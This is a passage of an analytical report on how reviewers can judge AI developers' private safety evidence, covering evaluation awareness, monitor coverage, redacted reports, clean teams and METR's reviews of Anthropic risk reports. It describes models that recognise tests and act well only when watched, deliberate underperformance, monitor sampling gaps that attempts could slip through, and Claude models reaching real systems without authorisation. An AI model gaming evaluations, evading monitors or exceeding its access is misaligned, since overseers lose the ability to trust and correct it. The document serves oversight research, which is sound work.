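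With these error rates, the evidence never reaches that limit. It is strongest after three passes, when it divides the odds by about 2.8. It then weakens because each extra test gives a safe model another chance to trigger a false alarm, while a model that recognises the tests always passes. If the false alarms are independent, 24 passes in a row would be slight evidence that the model is dangerous. A reviewer should therefore ask how often the developer's tests have flagged models that turned out to be harmless. If they never have, a clean record may show only that the tests are easy to pass.

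Because of this limit, the reviewer should also ask the developer how likely a dangerous model would be to recognise all the tests. However many such tests it ran, the developer can get a factor of 20.4 from them only if it puts that chance below 1/20.4, or about 4.9%. If it ran only two, the chance has to be below about 0.4%.

### What is known about evaluation awareness

Public evidence is not enough to determine this chance. TechRadar reported that researchers at Anthropic examined signals inside Claude Mythos Preview and found hidden awareness of evaluation in 7.6% of interactions. A developer that counted only the times a model openly mentioned being tested would miss these cases.

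The effect of a recognition rate like 7.6% depends on whether recognition is concentrated in certain models. If 7.6% of dangerous models would recognise every test, the passes could never divide the odds by more than 1/0.076, or about 13, which is not enough to explain the gap. If every dangerous model would instead recognise a random 7.6% of tests, each pass would divide the odds by about 3.6, and three passes would divide them by about 48. A reviewer should ask whether a model that recognises one test tends to recognise the others.

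The two calculations may not apply to a dangerous model, because the researchers measured a model that nobody has shown to be dangerous. thezvi expects awareness of being tested to undermine alignment assessments quite a bit, and a lot more if the model is dangerously misaligned. That seems right, since a model that is hiding misalignment has more reason to look for signs of a test. But recognizing a test makes it less informative only if that changes what the model does.

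Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 discussed evaluation awareness under the claim that the model could not undermine its alignment assessment. In a later report, in August, Anthropic argued that evaluation awareness only partly undermines such assessments, but acknowledged as a limitation that it may be more common than the company believes. METR has also raised objections on this point.

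Models' awareness of being tested also makes Anthropic's two unknown kinds of misalignment harder to distinguish. As thezvi points out, the context in "context-dependent" could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such a model might misbehave in most of its real work and still appear well behaved in every assessment.

A model can also mistake a real system for a simulated one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. If a model is more reckless when its environment appears simulated, some of its test failures will overstate how recklessly it behaves in ordinary use, and a developer could fairly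 give them less weight. But the same tendency causes harm when the environment is in fact real.

### What a record without failures proves

A developer may also point to many trials without a failure. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, a reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, provided that the trials represent real use. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 2% takes about 150 such trials, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

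These rates are per trial, but the developer's 0.1% is a probability per year. A model that fails in 0.1% of sessions and handles a million sessions a year would fail about a thousand times a year. The 3,000 trials would directly support the yearly figure only if each one represented a whole year of the model's use. No developer has such a record, so the developer must also argue that few failures lead to catastrophe, and the reviewer has to return to the later factors in the chain to assess that argument.

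A large scan can also miss relevant transcripts, as happened when Anthropic searched for cybersecurity incidents. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts with internet access that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. By the rule of three, cases worse than the four known ones would be rarer than about 1 in 160 million transcripts.

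That bound assumes the scan catches every such case. Its first stage searched for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, to Claude for review. The scan found all four known incidents again, but a scan that caught only 47% of such cases would have a 5% chance of doing the same. The four are also a narrow sample, since they all happened in evaluations built by the same partner.

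A catch rate of 47% would only about double the bound. The bigger problem is that the transcripts do not represent ordinary use, since they included red-team work, evaluations, training environments and logs from subagents (helper agents started by a main agent). A dangerous model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test could have added millions of clean transcripts to this count.

### The prior that the developer would need

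The reviewer can also run the calculation backwards. Reverse-Bayes analysis takes the developer's stated figure and the evidence it has disclosed, and works out what prior would connect them:

required prior odds = stated odds ÷ Bayes factor of the disclosed evidence

In the invented case, a developer that relied on the published record alone must have started at 0.5%, against the reviewer's 9.3%. If the developer also describes its private tests, without showing the results in detail, the required prior changes:

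| Disclosed evidence | Odds divided by | Prior needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Published record | 5 | 0.5% |
| Published record and two passes, with a 0.3 chance of shared recognition | 13.8 | 1.4% |
| Published record and one pass, with no recognition | 23.8 | 2.3% |
| Published record and two independent passes | 113 | 10.1% |

If the two passes were independent, the developer could have started slightly above the reviewer and still reached 0.1%. If the reviewer puts the risk of shared recognition at 0.3, the developer needs a prior of 1.4%. This gives the reviewer a specific number to ask about, though it doesn't prove that 1.4% is wrong. A developer that accepts the number should be able to defend it. If the developer says it started near 9%, it has more evidence than it has described, trusts its tests more than the reviewer does, or has given a lower figure than its own reasoning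 supports.

Readers can do a rough verbal version of this analysis using Anthropic's reports. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic made one argument from "prior expectations" and a separate one from the alignment assessment. The prior expectations drew on experience with earlier models, what training rewards, and how hard researchers find it to produce subtly misaligned models on purpose.

In August, Anthropic supported Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, with four sub-claims. Experience with earlier models makes it "unlikely", experiments with deliberately adversarial training and the actual training process each make it "somewhat unlikely", and the alignment assessment makes it "unlikely". A reviewer can treat the first three as the prior and the last as the test result, and ask how low the first three would have to bring the probability of such misalignment.

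The reviewer should not multiply the four sub-claims together as if they were independent. Experience with earlier models is reassuring partly because Anthropic did not find severe pervasive misalignment in them. If models can hide such misalignment from an assessment, the first and last sub-claims both become weaker, just as two tests do if a model can recognise them as tests.

### Disputed error rates and evidence about safeguards

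All of these calculations depend on a catch rate, and nobody has a set of naturally dangerous models to measure it on. Researchers can train misaligned models on purpose and count how many an assessment catches. If it catches 8 out of 10, the estimated rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 97.5%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a pass could then divide the odds by anything from 1.7 to 38. The required 20.4 is in that range, so two honest parties could disagree about whether one test explains the whole gap, even with results from the same ten models. A model that became dangerous by accident might also be harder to catch than one trained to be dangerous.

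Small choices in test design can also change the results. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reported Anthropic's warning that scores can change with whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended and how the answer options are arranged. Anthropic recommended that developers report statistical uncertainty and document how they configured their tests. A reviewer can ask for both without asking for confidential test content.

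The private evidence may be about something other than model tests, such as how likely the safeguards are to fail. In the four-factor chain, the reviewer put that chance at 40%. If the developer had records that justified 2%, those records alone would account for a twentyfold difference. A reviewer who considered only model tests might wrongly conclude that no private evidence could be strong enough to explain the gap.

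Records of safeguards can also count against the developer. According to thezvi's summary, part of Anthropic's case for Claim 5 is that a model would have to plan harm so often before succeeding that the company would catch it at least once. The number of attempts needed depends on how much of the model's activity the company monitors. The blog ai.rud.is reports from the August report that one automated monitor examined 25% of impactful tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of certain other internal traffic. At 25%, 11 attempts give about a 95% chance that the monitor examines at least one. At 0.2%, the same chance requires about 1,500 attempts, and the monitor still has to recognise the attempt as harmful. The cybersecurity incidents happened in the traffic that the company sampled at 0.2%.

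According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic describes some specific weaknesses of its monitoring only in the unredacted report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. This unseen evidence gives a reviewer a reason to raise the safeguards factor.

Sometimes the developer doesn't have the evidence either. The setting that turned off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for contractors also turned off the logging of what the filters would have flagged, so nothing reached human review. ai.rud.is reports that the company later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. No test of the model could have revealed the problem, because the fault was in how the company had configured its systems. Finding it took someone with access to those systems.

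## Arranging for the reviewer to see the developer's evidence

A developer that wants a reviewer to take its private evidence seriously can let the reviewer do anything from reading a redacted report to working in the developer's office. More access lets the reviewer check more, but it takes more of the developer's staff time and increases the risk that secrets reach competitors.

The reviewer also needs to know whether they have seen all the relevant results or only the ones that suited the developer. Take the test from the previous section, which catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Two independent passes divided the odds of danger by about 22.6. Suppose the developer ran five such tests but showed the reviewer only two passes. A dangerous model would pass at least two of the five about 26% of the time, and a safe one almost always would. The two passes then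 divide the odds by only about 3.8, which lowers the reviewer's figure from 2% to 0.53% rather than 0.09%. A useful question for each arrangement below is how the reviewer would find out about the other three tests.

### Redacted reports

A redacted report is the least burdensome option for the developer. Anyone can check its arithmetic and whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it cites. Readers have to trust the developer about the redacted passages, unless someone who has read the full text can describe what they contain.

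METR has reviewed evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered five redacted passages about Claude Opus 4.6, four of which Anthropic had labelled as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR thought that publishing them would have had downsides for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. Anthropic had also given METR information in private correspondence that the risk report omitted without marking the omission, so readers can't tell from the redactions alone how much is missing. METR did not assess whether the report should have included that information.

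Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. Readers of the report can adopt METR's conclusion, but they can't work out their own Bayes factor from the evidence.

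### The assurance checklist

A developer can also confirm specific statements in writing without handing over the records behind them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces a checklist of this kind. METR wrote down the assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on, and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one and why. The main assumptions were:

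- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly weaken its abilities in autonomy or AI research.
- The model had no unusual features that METR didn't know about, such as a scratchpad shared between many copies.
- The model did not do enough computation between one visible word and the next to think through something complex, such as how to underperform on a test.
- Nothing had made the model's written reasoning look misleadingly innocent. For example, Anthropic had not penalised it in training for writing down deceptive thoughts.
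- Nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any stage of training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught this.
- METR's access was good enough to draw out roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen.
- Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be.

The last item deals with the three missing tests. Without it, a developer can leave out a bad result without saying anything false. Once the developer has confirmed the item, leaving out an essential result makes that confirmation false, and its employees might notice. For this reason, METR asked Anthropic to let staff read the official answers.

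With a checklist, though, the reviewer still has to trust that whoever filled it in was honest and knew the facts. When Anthropic wrote its February 2026 risk rating, for instance, it would have confirmed in good faith, but wrongly, that its biological-weapons filters were always on. Follow-up questions help. Anthropic revised one of its answers after METR asked for more detail. The public sees less than the reviewer, because METR could publish the questions but not the answers.

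### Unredacted reports under a confidentiality agreement

If the developer shares the full report, the reviewer can check whether the hidden passages support the developer's claims, but may still have to trust the underlying data. In 2025, for example, Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more effective computing power it had used to train Claude Opus 4 than an earlier model, along with some of the method, but METR could not directly verify the estimates.

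The developer's main worry is a leak. METR limits the risk with an information silo, a small group that may see the material but may not discuss it with colleagues. In 2025 the group could talk to Anthropic's staff in a joint Slack channel, and Anthropic later let the group share the report with the rest of METR's core staff. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

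These precautions do not remove the risk. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, and that in May others tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR considered both to be near-misses. So a developer that cites security as a reason for limiting access may be sincere, even if the limit also serves its interests.

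The confidentiality agreement also let Anthropic read METR's review before publication. In 2025 Anthropic asked for no changes. In March 2026 METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained its models, and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the removed information.

In early 2026 Anthropic could also veto the whole review, because the two organisations were still piloting the process. How much the power to veto weakens a favourable review as evidence depends on whether outsiders would notice a missing review. They would have noticed in this case, because Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. The greater danger was that METR might soften its criticism to avoid a veto, and outsiders could not have detected this. METR said that it wanted future publication reviews to cover redactions only.

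A different arrangement that spring had the opposite weakness. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and non-public information, and none of them had a right to approve the final report. But any company could leave without public notice before approving the release of its information. If a fifth company had joined, seen unflattering findings and left, readers would not have known, so the published findings could be skewed toward favorable ones.

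METR acknowledged softer pressures. It depends on good relationships with the companies, set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Each decision to accept a redaction or omit a claim may be reasonable, but all such decisions make the developer look better.

### Interviews with staff

Interviews let a reviewer check a developer's written answers against what its employees believe. In 2025 METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the official checklist answers, so that they could not repeat them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could privately contact volunteers and other employees to arrange one-to-one conversations. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

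One interview is a weak check. If one in five of the employees who know the subject would contradict an official answer, interviewing one of them at random would miss the problem 80% of the time, while interviewing ten would miss it about 11% of the time. Volunteers are not a random sample, and someone with bad news may be more or less willing to come forward. Timing also matters, because once the developer has posted its answers for all staff to read, the reviewer may struggle to find anyone who hasn't seen them.

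Interviews take up staff time, and an employee may reveal more than the developer intended. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by thezvi, describes how OpenAI has dealt with this in its arrangement with Apollo Research, which is assessing its models. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers can then learn that OpenAI refused, but not what the employee said.

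### Tests in a secure enclave

The reviewer may also need to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to answer them, deliberately or by accident. A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a sealed part of a computer whose processor keeps the contents encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read them. The developer loads the model, the reviewer loads the tests, and only the outputs they agreed on in advance leave the enclave. The processor can also sign a digital fingerprint of the software and model inside, which lets the reviewer confirm that two tests used the same model.

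The reviewer can then be confident that the score is genuine and that the developer did not pick it from several attempts, if both sides agree to count every run. But the reviewer still has to trust the makers of the hardware, and trust that the fingerprinted model is the one the developer actually uses, with the same instructions and safeguards. An enclave produces new evidence that both sides share, but it doesn't reveal the tests that the developer had already run.

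The developer has to pay for the engineering and computing time, and some information still gets out. A list of 500 pass-or-fail results contains at most 500 bits, far less than 500 full transcripts would. But if the reviewer gets only these results, they can't look for signs that the model recognised the tests, so they should ask for at least a sample of the model's reasoning.

### Clean teams

Two competitors that plan to merge need to know each other's costs, prices and customers to judge what the merger is worth. Competition law restricts such exchanges before the deal closes, because the companies could use the information to coordinate their prices, and the deal might fall through. Their lawyers therefore set up a clean team, a small group kept separate from the people who could misuse the information. The team may see the confidential material but may pass on only agreed conclusions.

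The team usually consists of outside lawyers and consultants, sometimes with employees who have no part in pricing or sales. They work in a separate data room, and a lawyer checks each summary before it goes to the executives. The executives might learn how much the merger would save in total, but not what the other company charges any customer. If the deal collapses, the team destroys or returns the data, and its members may have to stay out of certain jobs for a time.

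In a dispute about risk, the reviewer and the developer could each nominate some members of a team that would read both sides' private tests and report only how informative they were. Suppose the team told the reviewer in the invented case that the developer's results divide the odds by between 3 and 5, without revealing what the tests contained. The reviewer's figure would fall from 2% to between 0.4% and 0.7%, which is still 4 to 7 times the developer's.

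But even a short conclusion can reveal a secret. In the earlier example of a jailbreak that defeats one of two safety filters, a clean team could announce only that the jailbreak works. A reviewer who knows that it defeats filter A can work out that the developer uses filter A. The team therefore has to consider what each side could infer from the conclusion and what that side already knows.

Agreement is also harder than in a merger, where the team mostly adds up costs and sales. A risk team has to judge how likely a dangerous model would be to pass a test, and the two sides may disagree about that very question. If the team may report only what all its members accept, it could hide a tenfold disagreement behind a vague sentence. It would be better to let members report separate estimates when they can't agree. Either way, people outside the team have to trust its judgement, because they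 can't see the evidence.

### The reanalysis of Medtronic's trials

Medicine offers a precedent in which a company gave outsiders all its trial data and they published what they found. Medtronic sold a bone-growth protein, rhBMP-2, under the brand name Infuse. Surgeons could use it to fuse bones in the spine instead of taking bone from the patient's hip. Carragee, Hurwitz and Weiner (2011), in *A Critical Review of Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein-2 Trials in Spinal Surgery*, examined 13 industry-sponsored publications, which attributed no adverse events to the protein among the 780 patients who had received it. Using other data, including documents from the US drug regulator, the researchers estimated that adverse events affected 10% to 50% of patients, depending on the type of operation.

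A gap of that size could have come from private evidence, because Medtronic held the patient-level records and its critics did not. In 2011 the company agreed to give Yale University its full trial data and about $2.5 million to arrange independent reviews. The Yale project, led by the cardiologist Harlan Krumholz, commissioned one team at the University of York in England and another at Oregon Health & Science University. The teams analysed the data separately and published their results in 2013.

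In the York review, *Safety and Effectiveness of Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein-2 for Spinal Fusion*, Simmonds, Brown, Heirs and colleagues (2013) found that the protein made successful fusion more likely but reduced pain by too little to matter clinically, and that patients given it had more pain soon after surgery. In the Oregon review, *Effectiveness and Harms of Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein-2 in Spine Fusion*, Fu, Selph, McDonagh and colleagues (2013) found no proven clinical advantage over a bone graft. They also concluded that early journal articles had misrepresented the benefits and harms, partly through selective reporting.

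The evidence Medtronic had held back did not support its more favorable view. A critic who assumed in 2011 that the company's optimism rested on reassuring unpublished data would have moved their own estimate in the wrong direction.

The two teams also estimated the cancer risk differently. The York team estimated that the protein roughly doubled the risk, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 4.54 times, and called the evidence inconclusive. The Oregon team estimated 3.45 times the risk at two years, with an interval from 1.98 to 6.00, but warned that cases were few and of varied types. Both had received the same data from Medtronic, so the difference came from their choices about which studies and time periods to include and how to analyse them. Using two teams let readers see how much those choices mattered, which a developer can't learn by giving its evidence to a single reviewer.

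The Medtronic precedent applies only in part to AI. Medtronic's trials had control groups and counted what happened to patients, whereas nobody has comparable trial data on AI catastrophes. Training details would also help a competitor build a better product more directly than patient records would. But a developer could copy the arrangement's main features by giving an intermediary every result, letting it choose the reviewers and paying in advance.

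### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. They can look for the missing tests themselves and notice problems that nobody thought to put on a checklist, such as a switched-off filter.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started to give this kind of access to a team from METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. According to the French technology site Clubic, six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague.

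Customer data, legally privileged messages and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic excluded architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share such details when a question about risk requires them. The six work in a silo, so even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see their material.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only within narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly that it considers the redactions excessive, without revealing what they cover. These terms are better for a reader than a general right to redact because, if test results fall outside the categories, Anthropic can't use confidentiality to explain why an unfavourable result is missing. The heavily redacted assessment of November 2026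 came from separate, older work, so it doesn't show how the new terms operate.

Anthropic reserves employee-like access for its top tier of evaluators, and so far only METR has it. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August report. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

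Negotiations over these terms were difficult. Earlier that month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, fearing that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. The parties had considered barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, similar to the job restrictions on a merger clean team, and having employees watch the evaluators at work. Having employees watch might prevent leaks, but an employee with something to report would be less likely to speak in front of a colleague.

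Extensive access to a developer does not guarantee that reviewers see complete data. Reuters described how the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. The nonprofits planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

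### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator may see all of the developer's evidence and still have a reason to judge it leniently. Anthropic's announcement says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Clubic reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for the first phase of its evaluation work, through Accenture's AI business, Faculty.

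Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI. Anthropic presents that experience as useful for assessing its models, but the work also gives Accenture a commercial reason to want its clients to trust those models. This doesn't show that Faculty's findings will be biased, but a reviewer should give a reassuring finding less weight than the same finding from an evaluator with no stake in the answer. Anthropic thinks governments or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such evaluations.

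Critics also question METR's independence. Some, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, point to links between Anthropic and the AI safety movement from which METR emerged. The nonprofit says on its *Featured Research* page that it takes no payment for its evaluations, but that developers have given it model access and tokens, the units they use to measure model usage. Access may matter more to METR than money would, since METR can't do its evaluations without access.

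### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It says that, depending on what each evaluation needs, it will give them some of the resources its own researchers use, including partly trained models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

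Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests do not draw out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring would reveal the reasoning behind an attempt. The claims correspond to the disposition and safeguards factors in a risk figure, so a reviewer could use the findings to revise each one separately. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable.

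thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators, but argued that access based on what each evaluation needs falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. The difference matters for finding omissions. Someone with a list of approved resources can examine what is on it thoroughly, but is less likely to come across a problem that neither side anticipated.

Relying on privileged evaluators at all is open to a broader objection. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. If the evidence stays secret, outsiders have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, which replaces one figure they can't check with another, though the second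 comes from someone with less reason to want it low.

### Reading silence and refused access

Sometimes a developer shows the reviewer no evidence. The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), explained why the reviewer should then treat silence as bad news.

Suppose a developer's private results would justify a risk figure of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% or 5%, all equally likely, and the developer can prove which. If it says nothing, the reviewer might assume the average, 3%. But a developer at 1% or 2% would do better to show its results, so silence must mean 3%, 4% or 5%, which average 4%. A developer at 3% would then show its results too, leaving 4% and 5%. A developer at 4% would rather prove it than let the reviewer assume 4.5%. Only a developer at 5% has nothing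 to gain from showing its results, so a sceptical reviewer who hears nothing should assume 5%.

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows why outsiders often can't infer bad news from silence. They may not know whether the silent party has any information to disclose. A developer that never ran a test looks the same as one that ran it and hid a failure. Confidentiality has a similar effect, because a developer might withhold even a good result if it would reveal how the developer trains its models.

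The effect on the invented reviewer is easy to calculate. Let h be the chance that the developer has run the test that catches 80% of dangerous models and is free to show the result. Assume that it would always show a pass if it could and would always hide a failure. Silence then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

(1 − 0.2h) / (1 − 0.95h)

| Chance that the developer has a result it could show | Silence multiplies the odds by | Reviewer's figure moves from 2% to |
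|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 3.4% |
| 90% | 5.7 | 10.3% |
| 100% | 16 | 24.6% |

A developer's silence about a test means little unless the reviewer is fairly sure that a result exists and that the developer would withhold it only because of what it shows. Checklists and narrow redaction rules can make the reviewer surer. If the developer has confirmed that it ran the test, and the agreed redactions don't cover the score, then h is close to 100% and a missing score is alarming.

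In practice, people tend to be too trusting when others withhold information. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. A second player then guessed the number. The second player earned more for an accurate guess, and the first earned more for a high one. The first players usually revealed high numbers and often hid low ones, which is the first step the theory predicts. But when they stayed silent, the second players guessed too high unless they had received repeated feedback about the true numbers. A reviewer of catastrophic risk gets almost no such feedback, because the catastrophes are rare or have never happened.

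A developer that refuses to allow a test, unlike one that hides a result, doesn't know for certain what the test would find, so a reviewer can infer at most what the developer feared. Anthropic reportedly withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from pre-release testing in the UK. The UK AI Security Institute had tested earlier Claude models, so a lack of any working relationship would not explain the decision. A tight release schedule or worries about the security of an unreleased model might explain it, and either could apply however safe the model was. A reviewer should ask Anthropic for its reason and whether other outside testers had the model before release. If they did, a general worry about secrecy would be a poor explanation for refusing the institute. If they didn't, the refusal is weaker evidence of what Anthropic expected British testers to find, but the reviewer also has less independent evidence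 that the model is safe.

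## What reviewers changed their minds about once they had seen unpublished evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the fullest public record of how private evidence affects disagreements. METR published five of these reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, and it saw unpublished material for each one.

| Review | Anthropic's claim | Unpublished material METR saw | METR's view |
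|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Full report, internal review, test samples, answers from staff | Agreed that the risk was low, and disputed parts of the argument |
| March 2026 | Among others, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not undermine its alignment assessment | Full report and private correspondence | Disagreed mainly about how much that assessment would catch |
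| May 2026 | Risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research is very low | Further internal material, plus some from an earlier review | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment risk in high-stakes settings is low | Internal version of the report only | Questioned the method and accepted that the risk was low |
| 5 November 2026 | Catastrophic risk from automated research is low | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Agreed, but thought an early warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

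METR accepted a rating of "low" in at least three of the five reviews, so nobody had to explain a gap as large as the hypothetical one between 2% and 0.1%. The reviews are more useful for showing which objections METR dropped after learning more and which it kept.

### The objections of October 2025

For the first review, METR read the unredacted report and a draft of the internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. It also saw samples from earlier alignment tests and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a threshold for dangerous autonomy. Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

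METR sorted its objections into two kinds. Objections about adequacy of information were that Anthropic had explained its evidence unclearly or could easily have supplied more. Objections about analytical rigor were that the reasoning didn't support a claim, or that Anthropic was too confident in it. METR called an objection minor if it was very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion, significant if it cast real doubt on some claim but didn't overturn that conclusion, and critical if it was likely to affect the conclusion.

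| Kind of objection | Minor | Significant | Critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reasoning | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Missing information | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 3 | 0 | 12 |

Many of the ten objections to reasoning were about how much a known result should count. For example, Anthropic had cited the ease of jailbreaking Opus 4 as one sign that the model was unreliable at complex tasks. METR thought this was barely any evidence, because a model can be easy to jailbreak and still be very capable. In other words, METR gave the result a Bayes factor close to 1, while Anthropic's was further from 1.

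Anthropic had also tested its auditing methods on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and the auditors had found the problem. METR wasn't surprised, since the behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger. It thought the trials revealed little about whether Anthropic would catch much rarer or more sophisticated misalignment. Both sides knew the results, so disclosing more about the trials would probably not have ended the disagreement.

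METR's minor objection about missing information concerned Opus 4's training. Anthropic argued that the model would have difficulty underperforming on purpose because the company had worked so hard to make it reliable. METR replied that Anthropic hadn't described this work. If the work had covered only short tasks, it would be weak evidence about whether the model was underperforming on long ones.

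The significant objection was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the complexity of the actions a model would need to take to sabotage safety research or poison later models' training data. METR pointed out that this complexity depends heavily on Anthropic's precautions. An outsider can't work it out from first principles, so Anthropic held evidence that could change a reviewer's estimate.

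Weak reasoning looks five times as common as missing information if you count objections, but the two are about equally common if you count the claims affected. METR graded the reasoning behind 16 claims and the information behind 15 of them, and found at least one significant problem with the reasoning for three claims and with the information for three. The numbers match because one complaint about missing information affected two pathways to catastrophe as well as the overall conclusion.

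Problems with reasoning and problems with information affected METR's agreement differently. METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims and "mostly" agreed with the other two, both of which had a significant problem in their reasoning but none in their information. For the two pathways where only information was lacking, METR still agreed that the risk was small. It may have filled the gap from its own knowledge, since it had already measured the length of tasks Claude models could complete. Sixteen claims from a single report are too few to establish a general rule.

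### Why the final count favours weak reasoning

An earlier draft of the same review listed 23 issues, 17 minor and 6 significant, compared with 12 in the published version. Between the two versions, Anthropic revised its report and answered some points in conversation or in writing. Some of the 12 published issues were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 must have disappeared.

A complaint about missing information is easy to resolve by supplying it, while a complaint about reasoning lasts until one side changes its mind or rewrites the argument. Complaints about missing information were therefore probably more likely to be dropped before publication. Even if all ten published objections to reasoning were in the draft, its other 13 issues could have been about missing information, which would have made that the more common kind.

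The published split of ten to two is therefore a better guide to what divided the two sides after they had shared evidence than to what divided them at the start. Private evidence may already have settled half the original disagreements, but a reviewer who reads only the finished review can easily conclude that it hardly mattered. The fall from 23 to 12 doesn't measure the effect of private evidence either, because Anthropic could have resolved some objections just by wording a claim more carefully.

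### The corrected answer on training pressure

The private evidence helped Anthropic's case most clearly with Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic said its assessment of Opus 4 also applied to this later model, and METR agreed based on redacted information. The only redactions METR considered material to its own assessment were the details of how the two models differed and estimates of the computing power behind Opus 4.

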